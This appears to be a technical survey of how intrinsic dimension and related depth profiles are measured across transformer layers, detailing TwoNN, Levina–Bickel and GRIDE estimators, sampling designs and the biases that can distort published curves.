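# Measuring the geometry of transformer layers: dimension estimators, outlier activations and which depth profiles survive correction

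## What a depth profile measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all are transformers, which turn a text into a set of vectors and pass them through a stack of layers. Small models have a dozen layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96. A depth profile is a curve of one geometric measure of those vectors, plotted against layer number. The measure might be the number of dimensions the vectors fill, how evenly they spread over those dimensions, or how similar they are to each other. Researchers look for peaks and dips in the curve and infer stages of processing from them, for example a stretch of layers in which the vectors encode the meaning of the input rather than its surface form. To judge such an interpretation, one has to know which vectors went into the curve and what the measure computes from them.

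### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 12 layers. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. It adds a vector for the token's position to each embedding, and a text of 20 tokens enters the first layer as 20 vectors. The layers change the numbers in these vectors, but not how many vectors there are or how many numbers each one has.

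Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors using those weights. Later tokens get no weight, so the fifth token's vector depends only on the first five tokens. The second, a small feed-forward network that most papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately.

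Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. The model adds the sublayer's output to that vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. For one token, with h for its vector, a layer of GPT-2 computes

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

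h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where the attention term also uses the normalised vectors of the earlier tokens. The result h″ is the token's hidden state after that layer, and the next layer starts from it. If the embeddings count as layer 0, GPT-2 produces 13 hidden states for every token. After the last layer, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for models of this type, the final token's hidden state goes through one more normalisation and then through a matrix that converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Those scores give the prediction.

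Norm stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean. Early transformers normalised the output of each sublayer, whereas modern ones normalise the input (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In modern models, only the copy that enters a sublayer has a standard length. The residual stream keeps accumulating sublayer outputs, and its vectors can grow from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found such growth in the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A measure computed on raw hidden states therefore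 describes vectors that sublayers receive only after normalisation.

"The vectors at layer 10" can also mean either the residual stream after that layer or an update added to the stream, and the two give different depth profiles. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use the residual stream after both sublayers have added their outputs, which the HuggingFace software library returns as hidden_states. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured 28 models at two places, the residual stream after the layer and the MLP component before the addition. The MLP curves had clear peaks and steep declines, while the residual-stream curves changed more gradually, as one would expect, since each hidden state contains the previous one plus an update. *Do Language Models Use Their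 Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the same fact to define a layer's contribution as the difference between two successive hidden states.

The number of measuring points depends on the architecture. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same normalised input, so there is no intermediate state between them, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 measuring points for its 28 layers. In ModernBERT, the sublayers follow one another and the embedding layer has its own normalisation, so the same paper counts two points per layer plus two. The last measuring point needs separate care in almost every architecture. Schulte and Rügamer left the final layer out of most of their plots because a normalisation applied only there changes the vectors drastically. This normalisation alone may explain a sudden jump at the right-hand end of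 a published profile.

### From hidden states to a curve

*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) describes the simplest form of the procedure. N texts pass through a model with L layers, and keeping one hidden state per text at each layer gives L sets of N vectors. The depth profile plots one number computed from each set, in layer order. Layers within one model are comparable in at least one respect, because every hidden state has the same number of coordinates. A rise in the curve therefore cannot come from wider vectors, as it could in an image network whose layers differ in size.

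Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 and layer 16 of a 32-layer model both sit at 0.5. Relative depth lines up the ends of the curves but does not guarantee that features in the middle line up. The five models that Cheng and colleagues studied all have 32 layers, yet the stretch of high dimension begins around layer 6 or 7 in four of them and around layer 17 in the fifth, OPT-6.7B. Janapati and Ji reduce each curve to the area under it divided by the number of layers, so that a deeper model does not score higher merely for having more layers. This makes models easy to rank but removes the curve's shape, which is what most readers of a depth profile want to interpret.

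### Intrinsic dimension and directions of variance

Each point on a loosely rolled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, one along the length and one across the width. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is therefore two. Each hidden state may have 768 or 4,096 coordinates, and the intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the set locally.

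One can measure this number without unrolling the sheet by counting how many other points fall inside a small sphere around a chosen point. Doubling the radius takes in about twice as many points along a thread, four times as many on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. If the count grows like the radius to the power d, the dimension is d. The answer depends on the radius. The points fill a solid when the radius is smaller than the thickness of the paper, and once it reaches the next turn of the roll, the sphere includes points that are far away along the sheet.

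Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the straight direction along which the points vary most, then the next one at a right angle to it, and so on. The rolled sheet varies in three directions, so counting directions gives three, although the intrinsic dimension is two. A summary based on variance can also give a number lower than the intrinsic dimension. A solid block a hundred times longer than it is wide or high has more than 99.9 per cent of its variance along one direction, so such a summary would make it look like a line, although small neighbourhoods inside it are three-dimensional. The two kinds of measure can therefore give different results for the same hidden states even when both are calculated correctly.

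Papers sometimes use "intrinsic dimension" for different quantities, whose values cannot be compared directly. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the term for the number of principal components that explain 95 per cent of the variance among the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token's embedding. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances to the two nearest neighbours, and reports maxima of about 19 to 22 for six models whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates.

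Strictly defined, intrinsic dimension is a limit as the radius shrinks to zero. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the hidden states of a language model have dimension zero under this definition, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts and a countable set of points has no extension. They also prove that the limit cannot increase from one layer to the next if there is a bound on how much each layer stretches distances. Published estimates do increase, so they are not measuring the quantity in the definition.

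A depth profile may describe something real about a finite sample even if the dimension of the underlying surface never changes. If a ribbon is so narrow that all the neighbours of a point lie ahead of it or behind it, an estimate from those neighbours gives a dimension near one. If a layer stretches the ribbon sideways, the neighbours spread out in two directions and the estimate rises towards two, even though the ribbon was two-dimensional all along. A rise in "dimension" is therefore best understood as a change in how neighbouring points lie at the distances the sample can resolve.

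### Two samples from the same layer

A depth profile also depends on which vectors are measured. The hidden states of one layer form a grid, with a row for each text and a column for each token position. Most studies use either a single row or a single column, which share at most one vector.

The last-token sample takes the final entry of every row. Cheng and colleagues chose it because attention only reaches backwards, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information about the whole text, and because the model predicts the next token from it. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and computed the dimension on partitions of 10,000 sequences. Such a cloud shows how a model separates different contexts from one another at a given depth. It describes a population of texts, which can be of almost any kind. Joshi and colleagues, for example, used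 multiple-choice questions, where the model has to give its answer at the last token.

The within-prompt sample takes every entry of a single row. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated one dimension per text and layer for 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, from the Pile, a large collection of mixed sources. This sample shows how varied the tokens of one text are at a given depth, so it can characterise an individual text, which a last-token sample cannot. Viswanathan and colleagues used the profiles to train a simple classifier, which distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. They consider the estimates reliable only for texts of roughly 500 tokens or more.

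The two designs give different numbers. Viswanathan and colleagues report dimensions of order 40 for last-token samples and of order 10 within prompts. The same intervention can also change the two measurements in opposite directions, which is a bigger problem for combining results. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the dimension in the middle layers fell. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within a prompt, it rose, on average over all 2,244 texts. They then built a last-token sample from the same texts and the same model, Llama-3-8B, and the shuffled version again had the lower peak. The reversal therefore comes from the design and not from a difference in corpus or software.

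The cause is less clear. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the high dimension of last-token samples to the weak semantic relation between separate texts, but they also attribute the low dimension of shuffled last-token samples to a lack of shared semantic content. The same cause would have to raise the estimate in one comparison and lower it in the other. Their observation does not depend on this explanation, however, and it shows that a rise under shuffling within prompts does not contradict a fall in a last-token sample.

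The problem affects cosine similarity as well as intrinsic dimension. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree. Schulte and Rügamer found that its average over last tokens was almost constant across layers, at about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia. They contrast this with the increase that Viswanathan's group reported across Llama's layers for tokens of the same prompt. They argue that this increase is to be expected, because tokens of one prompt are processed together and take in information from the same neighbours.

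A fair check keeps the sampling design and varies something else, such as text length. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) again used last tokens, but from texts of 100 words instead of 20 tokens, and found a mid-layer peak in all its models. Some samples fit neither design. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 mathematics questions and estimates dimension from each point's 20 nearest neighbours. Those neighbours could all come from the answer to one question or from 20 different answers, and we cannot tell which from the estimate.

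The slices also differ in whether they include the first token. A within-prompt sample includes it unless the researcher removes it, while a last-token sample includes it only when a text is one token long. The first token often has massive activations, which are hidden-state values orders of magnitude larger than the typical one.

### Two well-known profiles and what can distort them

Researchers have interpreted two depth profiles more than any others. In the first, intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the early or middle layers and then falls. In the second, matrix entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a set of hidden states, drops around the middle of the network.

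Either shape can change without any change in the model. The choice of estimator can affect it, because the common ones fall further below the true dimension as that dimension grows, as Schulte and Rügamer showed on artificial data. So can the neighbourhood scale, which is how near or far the neighbours used in the estimate are. The sample can reverse a result even within one design. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in a last-token comparison that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when they matched the two groups for word frequency and number of different words. Massive activations at a handful of tokens can supply most of the variance in a within-prompt sample. Outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with an unusually large mean or variance over many tokens,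 can make vectors look alike even if they differ in every other coordinate. Because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, the distances between them can increase even where their directions stay the same.

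## Estimating dimension from distances to neighbours

Most published profiles of intrinsic dimension come from TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator or GRIDE, all of which estimate dimension from ratios of distances between neighbouring points. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) point out that the more direct method, counting the points inside a growing sphere, is accurate only if the sample grows exponentially with the dimension. Their own method, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

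### How TwoNN works

A hidden state from a layer has its nearest neighbour at distance r₁ and its second nearest at distance r₂. If the sample fills d dimensions around this state with uniform density out to r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ centred on the state. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The chance that r₁ is at most half of r₂ is therefore (1/2)^d, and the chance that it is at most a fraction u of r₂ is u^d.

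Let μ = r₂/r₁ be the ratio of the two distances. The ratio is larger than some number m exactly when the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/m of the point, which has probability m^(−d). The probability that the ratio is at most μ is therefore

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

This law does not depend on density, so the ratio μ has the same distribution in crowded and sparse regions, even though distances are shorter in crowded ones. Facco and colleagues derive the law from a Poisson process, which scatters points independently at a constant rate. In that model, the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour and the volume of the shell between the first and second neighbours are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Dividing the shell's volume by the ball's cancels the unknown density and gives μ^d − 1.

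TwoNN estimates dimension by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more nearly equal as the dimension increases. In one dimension, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. In two dimensions a quarter do, and in 20 dimensions about one in a million.

The law also implies that the natural logarithm of μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. For a sample of N points, the average of ln μ is therefore close to 1/d, and inverting it gives the estimate:

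d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses N − 1 instead of N, which removes a small bias but makes no practical difference for thousands of points.

If a hidden state's nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and its second nearest is at 10.5, then μ = 1.05 and ln μ = 0.0488. If ln μ averages 0.0488 over the whole sample, the estimated dimension is 1/0.0488, or about 20. An average of 0.02 would give 50, which corresponds to a second neighbour at about 10.2 when the nearest is at 10. A difference of about 3 per cent in the second distance, if it holds across the sample, therefore changes the estimate from 20 to 50.

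Random error is rarely the main problem with a TwoNN curve. A single point gives an imprecise estimate of dimension, because the standard deviation of ln μ is as large as its mean, but averaging over N independent ratios reduces the relative error to about 1/√N. This is 1 per cent for 10,000 last-token hidden states and 3 per cent for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The ratios are not fully independent, since two points that are each other's nearest neighbour share the distance r₁, but according to Denti and colleagues, earlier tests found that removing shared neighbours barely changed the estimates.

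The formula averages the logarithms and then inverts the result. Inverting each point's logarithm before averaging does not work, because a few points with almost equal distances produce enormous values. The median ratio μ can also be used to estimate the dimension. Half of the ratios lie below it, so setting F to one half gives d = ln 2 / ln μ, a formula that also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). A median ratio of 1.05 gives a dimension of about 14, whereas an average logarithm of ln 1.05 gives about 20.

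### Fitting a line and discarding the largest ratios

Facco and colleagues do not use the average in their own algorithm. They rearrange the law into

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = d · ln μ

which is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They sort the N ratios, use i/N as the value of F for the i-th smallest, plot the left-hand side against ln μ and fit the line. As the sample grows, this version and the average converge to the same value. The plot has an additional use as a check on the assumptions, because points that bend away from the line show that the ratios do not follow the law.

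The largest ratios lie at the far end of the line and strongly affect its slope, so Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10 per cent. They tested the effect on three artificial data sets of 2,500 points each.

| Data set | True dimension | All ratios | Largest 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube with opposite faces joined | 14 | 14.09 | 13.91 |
| Rolled sheet | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Heavy-tailed cloud (Cauchy) | 20 | 6.05 | 22.16 |

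Discarding hardly affects the first two data sets. In the heavy-tailed cloud, a few outlying points have one close neighbour and a distant second neighbour, and they lower the estimate from above 20 to 6.

This practice works for the regression, where each remaining ratio keeps its rank among all N, but not for the averaging formula. The largest tenth of the ratios supplies about a third of the sum in the average even if the law holds exactly, so leaving those points out of both N and the sum would raise the estimate by 34 per cent. A paper that reports "TwoNN" should therefore state which version it used and what fraction of ratios it discarded.

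### Using more than two neighbours

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, had already used a Poisson approximation to estimate dimension from the distances between close neighbours. Their estimator follows from the same argument as TwoNN, with a ball that reaches the k-th neighbour. The k − 1 nearer neighbours lie independently and uniformly inside it, so the logarithm of r_k/r_j averages 1/d over them. For a single point x, this gives

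d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(r_k/r₁) + ln(r_k/r₂) + … + ln(r_k/r_(k−1))]

With k = 2, the Levina–Bickel estimator uses only ln(r₂/r₁), as TwoNN does. Many papers call the Levina–Bickel estimator "MLE", for maximum likelihood estimator, although the averaging form of TwoNN is also a maximum likelihood estimator.

Getting one number for a layer requires combining the estimates d(x) from all points. Levina and Bickel took their plain average. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) recounts how MacKay later showed that the likelihood instead leads to averaging 1/d(x) and inverting the result. If the model holds, the plain average is about 6 per cent too high at k = 20 and has no finite expected value at k = 2. Most software and papers now use MacKay's rule, but older results may use the plain average.

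If the density is uniform and the ratios are independent, using k neighbours instead of TwoNN's two divides the variance of the estimate by about k − 1. But the density then has to be uniform out to the k-th neighbour. The neighbourhoods of different points also overlap more as k grows, so the distances are less independent than the formula requires.

GRIDE reduces the overlap by using only one ratio per point, but between more distant neighbours. For two ranks n₁ < n₂, the ratio is μ = r_(n₂)/r_(n₁). To find its distribution, Denti and colleagues move outward one neighbour at a time. The step from neighbour j to neighbour j + 1 multiplies the distance by some factor. The logarithm of that factor follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(jd), independently of the other steps. Adding up the logarithms from n₁ to n₂ leads to the probability density

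f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1)], for μ > 1

where B is the beta function, here a constant that makes the total probability one. For n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, the bracket in the numerator has exponent zero and B(1, 1) equals one. What remains is d · μ^(−d − 1), the derivative of F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d). TwoNN is therefore the special case of GRIDE for the first two neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues published the method in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (2022).

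Studies of language models usually set n₂ to twice n₁. The neighbourhood scale k is the rank of the farther neighbour, so k = 2 gives TwoNN and k = 64 compares the 64th neighbour with the 32nd. (Doimo's formulas use k for the nearer one.) For large k, the average of ln μ approaches (ln 2)/d, so GRIDE measures how much wider a ball must become to hold twice as many points. In 20 dimensions, the radius must grow by about 3.5 per cent.

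The GRIDE estimate has no closed formula, so the software searches numerically for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Doimo shows that the likelihood has a single maximum, so the search cannot end at a wrong peak. For 50,000 images the search took 0.28 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to compute the distances.

### Noise, curvature, uneven density and duplicates

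TwoNN works well on real data when the dimension is low. Facco and colleagues applied it to fewer than 700 images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the horizontal angle of the face, its vertical angle and the direction of the light vary between images, and the estimate was 3.5. TwoNN can therefore work on vectors with as many coordinates as a hidden state of Llama-3-8B. It fails when nearby points do not look like a uniform sample from a flat d-dimensional patch.

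Noise usually raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space, using a single random number to place each point, so the true dimension was one. They then added a little random noise to all three coordinates, and TwoNN returned 2.99. The nearest neighbours were so close together that noise accounted for most of the distance between them. Because noise spreads in every direction, TwoNN correctly measured the dimension of the noisy cloud at that distance instead of the dimension of the spiral. Adding more points makes the problem worse because it brings the nearest neighbours closer together. Comparing more distant neighbours, as GRIDE does at larger k, reduces the influence of the noise.

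Curvature can bias the estimate either way. On a bent line, straight-line distances cut across the bend, and they shorten the distance to the farther neighbour more. The ratio of the farther distance to the nearer one therefore falls, and the estimate rises. A sphere whose surface has more than two dimensions closes up on itself, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate falls. Both effects are small if the neighbours are much closer than the radius of curvature. With two neighbours and enough points, the estimate for the rolled sheet was 2.01, so curvature had little effect there, but it matters more at larger k.

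The density can vary across the sample, as long as it is nearly constant around each point out to the farthest neighbour used. Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on a Gaussian cloud, which is densest in the middle, and on Cauchy data in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. The estimates approached the true value as the sample grew towards 25,000 points, fastest in the lowest dimension. Density changes within a neighbourhood cause larger errors. If many points have one close neighbour and a second much farther away, the ratio of the second distance to the first becomes large and the estimate drops.

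Duplicates are the extreme case, because if two hidden states are identical, r₁ is zero and the ratio is infinite. With three identical states, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Near-duplicates cause no error message but can distort the estimate as much. Suppose 99 points out of 100 have an average ln μ of 0.05, which corresponds to a dimension of 20. The last point has a near-copy at distance 0.1 and its next neighbour at 10, so its ln μ is 4.6. The average formula then gives a dimension of 10.5, about half the correct value. The regression estimate without the largest 10 per cent of ratios would hardly change.

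In a last-token sample from texts of equal length, duplicates are common at layer 0 of a language model. Attention has not yet moved information between tokens, so two texts that end in the same token have identical vectors, and 10,000 texts provide only as many distinct points as there are different final tokens. Context separates these duplicates in later layers, but texts with the same last token may stay unusually close for some layers. Removing exact duplicates solves the numerical problem of zero distances, but it leaves layer 0 with fewer points than the other layers, so its estimate describes larger distances.

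### Underestimation at high dimension

Besides the errors described so far, which depend on the data set, TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE share a systematic error that appears even with clean, uniform points when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from a ball of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied the scikit-dimension versions of TwoNN and Levina–Bickel (k = 20). Both estimates fell below the true dimension, and the gap widened strongly as the dimension grew. Other values of k did not remove the gap. In a second test, they placed a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates. The estimates were still too low but hardly changed with the number of coordinates.

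Doimo reports a similar experiment with GRIDE, using 32,000 points spread uniformly over a hypercube. With a true dimension of 2, the estimate was 1.97 from the first and second neighbours and 1.98 from the 16th and 32nd. With a true dimension of 50, the corresponding estimates were 34 and 30. TwoNN would also give 34, which is 32 per cent too low even with three times as many points as most studies of language models use for one estimate.

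The error arises because even the nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. Suppose 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, a sphere around the centre needs a radius of 0.014 to contain one point on average. In 50 dimensions it needs a radius of 0.84, so the neighbourhood is almost as large as the whole data set. Increasing the sample to 32,000 points only reduces this radius to 0.81. In addition, 99.5 per cent of the volume of a 50-dimensional ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius, so nearly every point is close to the edge. A sphere around such a point soon extends into empty space. The number of neighbours inside it then grows more slowly than r^d, so the ratios are too large and the estimated dimension is too small.

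Sharp boundaries probably make TwoNN underestimate the dimension of hypercubes and Gaussian clouds. The geometry suggests this, as do later experiments by Doimo and by Schulte and Rügamer, although Facco and colleagues state in one place that boundaries cause an overestimate. Boundaries can matter even in two dimensions if the neighbourhoods are large. For a uniform two-dimensional sample, Doimo obtained 1.930 ± 0.001 from the 256th and 512th neighbours. The true value of 2 lies far outside this interval because the error margin covers random variation but not a failure of the uniform-density assumption. Narrow error bands around a published depth profile have the same limitation.

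The problem also affects estimators that don't use distance ratios. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) consider all estimators then available unreliable when the data are too sparse locally, and they propose one based on tangent spaces. Another estimator, DANCo, uses angles as well as distances and is calibrated by comparing the data with artificial samples of the same size and known dimension. This corrects the bias if the data resemble the artificial samples, which fill a ball uniformly. On the 20-dimensional Cauchy data, which do not resemble them, Facco and colleagues got about 13 from DANCo and about 22 from TwoNN.

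### Lower bounds and the shape of a curve

Because of this underestimation, many papers call their estimates lower bounds. This caution is justified for high estimates. In the introductory comparison of sampling designs, last-token samples had estimated dimensions of around 40, which is above the 34 that Doimo obtained for a true dimension of 50. If the hidden states resembled points in a hypercube, their true dimension would be well over 50.

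However, the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Noise raised the estimate for the spiral from one to almost three, and the Cauchy data gave 22 for a true dimension of 20. Saying "at least 20" is reasonable if sparse sampling and edges are the main sources of error, and a researcher who says it should give some reason to think they are.

Lower bounds also help little in comparing layers. If the dimension is at least 15 in layer 5 and at least 20 in layer 15, it could still be higher in layer 5. The usual reply is that only the shape of the curve matters, and a bias common to all layers does not change it. Schulte and Rügamer accept that relative comparisons would be meaningful if the bias were consistent, but argue that it is not, because the estimates rise across layers where, by their proof, the true dimension cannot.

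If the error depends only on the true dimension, as it does for a series of hypercubes with the same number of points, the depth profile is still usable for ranking layers. In Doimo's experiment, the estimates for true dimensions of 2 and 50 were 1.97 and 34. Such an error flattens a peak but leaves it in the same layer, so the ranking stays correct even though the dimension values are unreliable.

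In a real network, the arrangement of the points also changes from layer to layer. Changes in clustering, in the tails of the cloud or in the number of near-copies affect the estimate, whereas multiplying all vectors by the same number does not, because that number cancels in the ratios. Suppose the true dimension is 20 in every layer, and one hidden state in a hundred has a near-copy in the early layers but not in the middle ones. With the distances from the earlier example, the averaging formula would give an estimate that rises from 10.5 in the early layers to 20 in the middle ones.

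An easy test for this error is to remove exact duplicates from every layer, then compute the profile both with the averaging formula and with the regression that discards the largest ratios. If the rise appears only with the averaging formula, a few points with extreme ratios produced it. If it appears with both, near-copies of a few hidden states cannot explain it, but a change in density or in the distance to the edge of the cloud still could. A plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ for each layer also shows whether the ratios follow the assumed law equally well at the bottom and at the top of the rise.

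## Choosing the neighbourhood scale and the sample of texts

A dimension estimate based on neighbour distances describes a cloud of hidden states only at the distance of the neighbours it uses. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* that a dimension reported without its scale can mislead. The researcher sets that distance partly by choosing the neighbourhood scale k, the rank of the farther neighbour that GRIDE compares, and partly by choosing the sample of texts, which determines the hidden states that can be neighbours.

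### Looking for a plateau

A scale analysis repeats the estimate over a range of k. Doimo starts with the first and second neighbours, doubles both ranks at each step, and plots the estimates on a logarithmic axis. One then looks for a plateau, where the estimate hardly changes, and takes that value as the dimension.

Doimo's test on a noisy spiral shows why a plateau might exist. The test used 20,000 points along a spiral in a plane, with random noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to both coordinates. The correct dimension is one, as with the noisy spiral of Denti and colleagues. The estimate was two when the neighbours were closer than 0.001 on average, and fell to one when they were more than ten times that distance away. At a much larger k, the neighbourhood would reach the next turn of the spiral and the estimate would rise again. But a large k does not always raise the estimate,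 because the edges of a sample lower it.

This curve has two flat stretches, at dimensions two and one, so flatness alone does not identify the right scale. The researcher also has to know how large the noise is, and it is not obvious what "noise" means for a language model. The same text always produces the same hidden state, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement error. The noise is instead small variation that the researcher considers irrelevant, such as the effect of a distant word in the context. Someone who wants to study that variation should use a small k.

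Real data do not always have a clear plateau. For 6,742 images of the handwritten digit one, Doimo's estimates rose from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank. For 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, the GRIDE estimate stayed at about 17.2 over a fourfold range of scales. A single published number could come from either kind of curve, so a paper should show the estimates over the whole range of k, at least for an early, a middle and a late layer.

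A plateau over a wide range of k can cover a narrow range of distances. In a uniform cloud of dimension d, the radius of a neighbourhood of k points grows like k to the power 1/d. Raising k from 16 to 512 makes the neighbourhood almost six times as wide in two dimensions, but only 19 per cent wider in 20 dimensions. A flat curve is therefore much weaker evidence that the estimate holds across distances for a layer with an estimated dimension of 20 than for a low-dimensional surface.

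### GRIDE or a thinned sample

TwoNN always uses the two nearest neighbours, so it has no k to vary. To measure the dimension at larger distances, Facco and colleagues apply it to random subsets of half the points, a quarter, an eighth and so on. In smaller subsets, each point's two nearest neighbours are farther away. For a flat plane with slight noise in many directions, the estimate settled at two when about 1,000 points remained.

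Doimo compares GRIDE and TwoNN on one axis by dividing the number of points by the average rank of the two neighbours each method uses. This ratio measures how finely an estimate resolves the data. GRIDE at k = 64 uses the 32nd and 64th neighbours, whose average rank is 48, so the ratio for 10,000 last-token hidden states is 208. TwoNN uses the first and second neighbours, whose average rank is 1.5, so it reaches the same ratio only when the sample is thinned to about 312 points. Thinning to that size raises TwoNN's random error from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

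With thinning, noise also affects the estimate up to larger scales. The distance to a nearest neighbour varies widely from point to point, so even in a sparse subset some points have two neighbours within the range of the noise. The distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours vary much less. In the spiral test, the thinned data still favoured two dimensions over one when the average neighbour distance was four times the noise, whereas GRIDE favoured one dimension at three times the noise. In another test, with 16,000 points on a noisy spiral in three-dimensional space, GRIDE estimated a dimension of 1.006 at a scale where TwoNN, applied to a subset of about 750 points, estimated 1.3.

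The choice matters less when the sample is very large. Doimo compared the two methods on 90,000 images at eight stages of the image network ResNet152 and got similar results. The thinned estimates were less stable at the stage with the highest dimension, and a full scale analysis took about twice as long.

### Rules for picking k

A depth profile needs one number per layer, so most researchers settle on a single k. The most flexible method is to choose k separately for each layer. Cheng and colleagues say in their main text that they did this, selecting a plateau by eye, but their appendix lists one k for all layers of each model and corpus. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, also choose by eye, using one k for each model or for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). They take the k at which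 the curve is flattest for as many layers as possible. Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, average the estimates over all layers of a checkpoint and take the k at which this average settles at its maximum. Others fix k in advance or report several values.

The three papers that select k from a plateau or a maximum use k for the nearer neighbour, so the table lists twice their values to match the convention used here.

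| Study | Rule | What shares one k | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Plateau chosen by eye | All layers of one model on one corpus | 32 to 256 for intact texts, 16 to 512 for shuffled texts |
| Cheng and Antonello | Flattest curve for most layers, by eye | All layers of one model or checkpoint | 32 to 128 |
| Nakagi and colleagues | Average over layers settles at its maximum | All layers of one checkpoint | Chosen anew for each checkpoint |
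| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Fixed in advance (Levina–Bickel estimator) | All layers | 20 |
| Osman and colleagues | No selection | All layers | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, all reported |

Using a different k for each layer can make the estimated dimension change between layers when the true dimension does not. If two layers both contained Doimo's 50-dimensional hypercube, the estimate would drop from 34 with k = 2 in the first layer to 30 with k = 32 in the second. Using one k for all layers prevents this error, but its value still affects the height of a peak. In ResNet152, the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, and they fell most where the dimension was highest, so a larger k gives a flatter profile.

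Choosing the k with the highest average estimate can also select a scale at which noise dominates. On the noisy spiral, this rule would choose the plateau at two instead of the correct plateau at one. Layers with high estimates also contribute most to the average, so the selected k may suit them better than the other layers. If k changes between checkpoints, the change in scale may account for part of an apparent change during training.

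A value of k chosen by eye is hard to reproduce. Cheng and colleagues analysed Pythia-6.9B with samples of 10,000 short texts from the Pile, as did Cheng and Antonello. For the checkpoint after 64,000 training steps, Cheng and colleagues used k = 128, while Cheng and Antonello used k = 32. Cheng and colleagues checked that halving or doubling k barely changed their curves. However, doubling k hardly widens the neighbourhood in high dimensions, and some of their comparisons use values of k that differ by more than a factor of two. For Llama on a corpus of novels, for example, they used k = 64 for intact texts and k = 256 for shuffled ones. Estimating the dimension of both sets of texts at both values of k would separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of scale.

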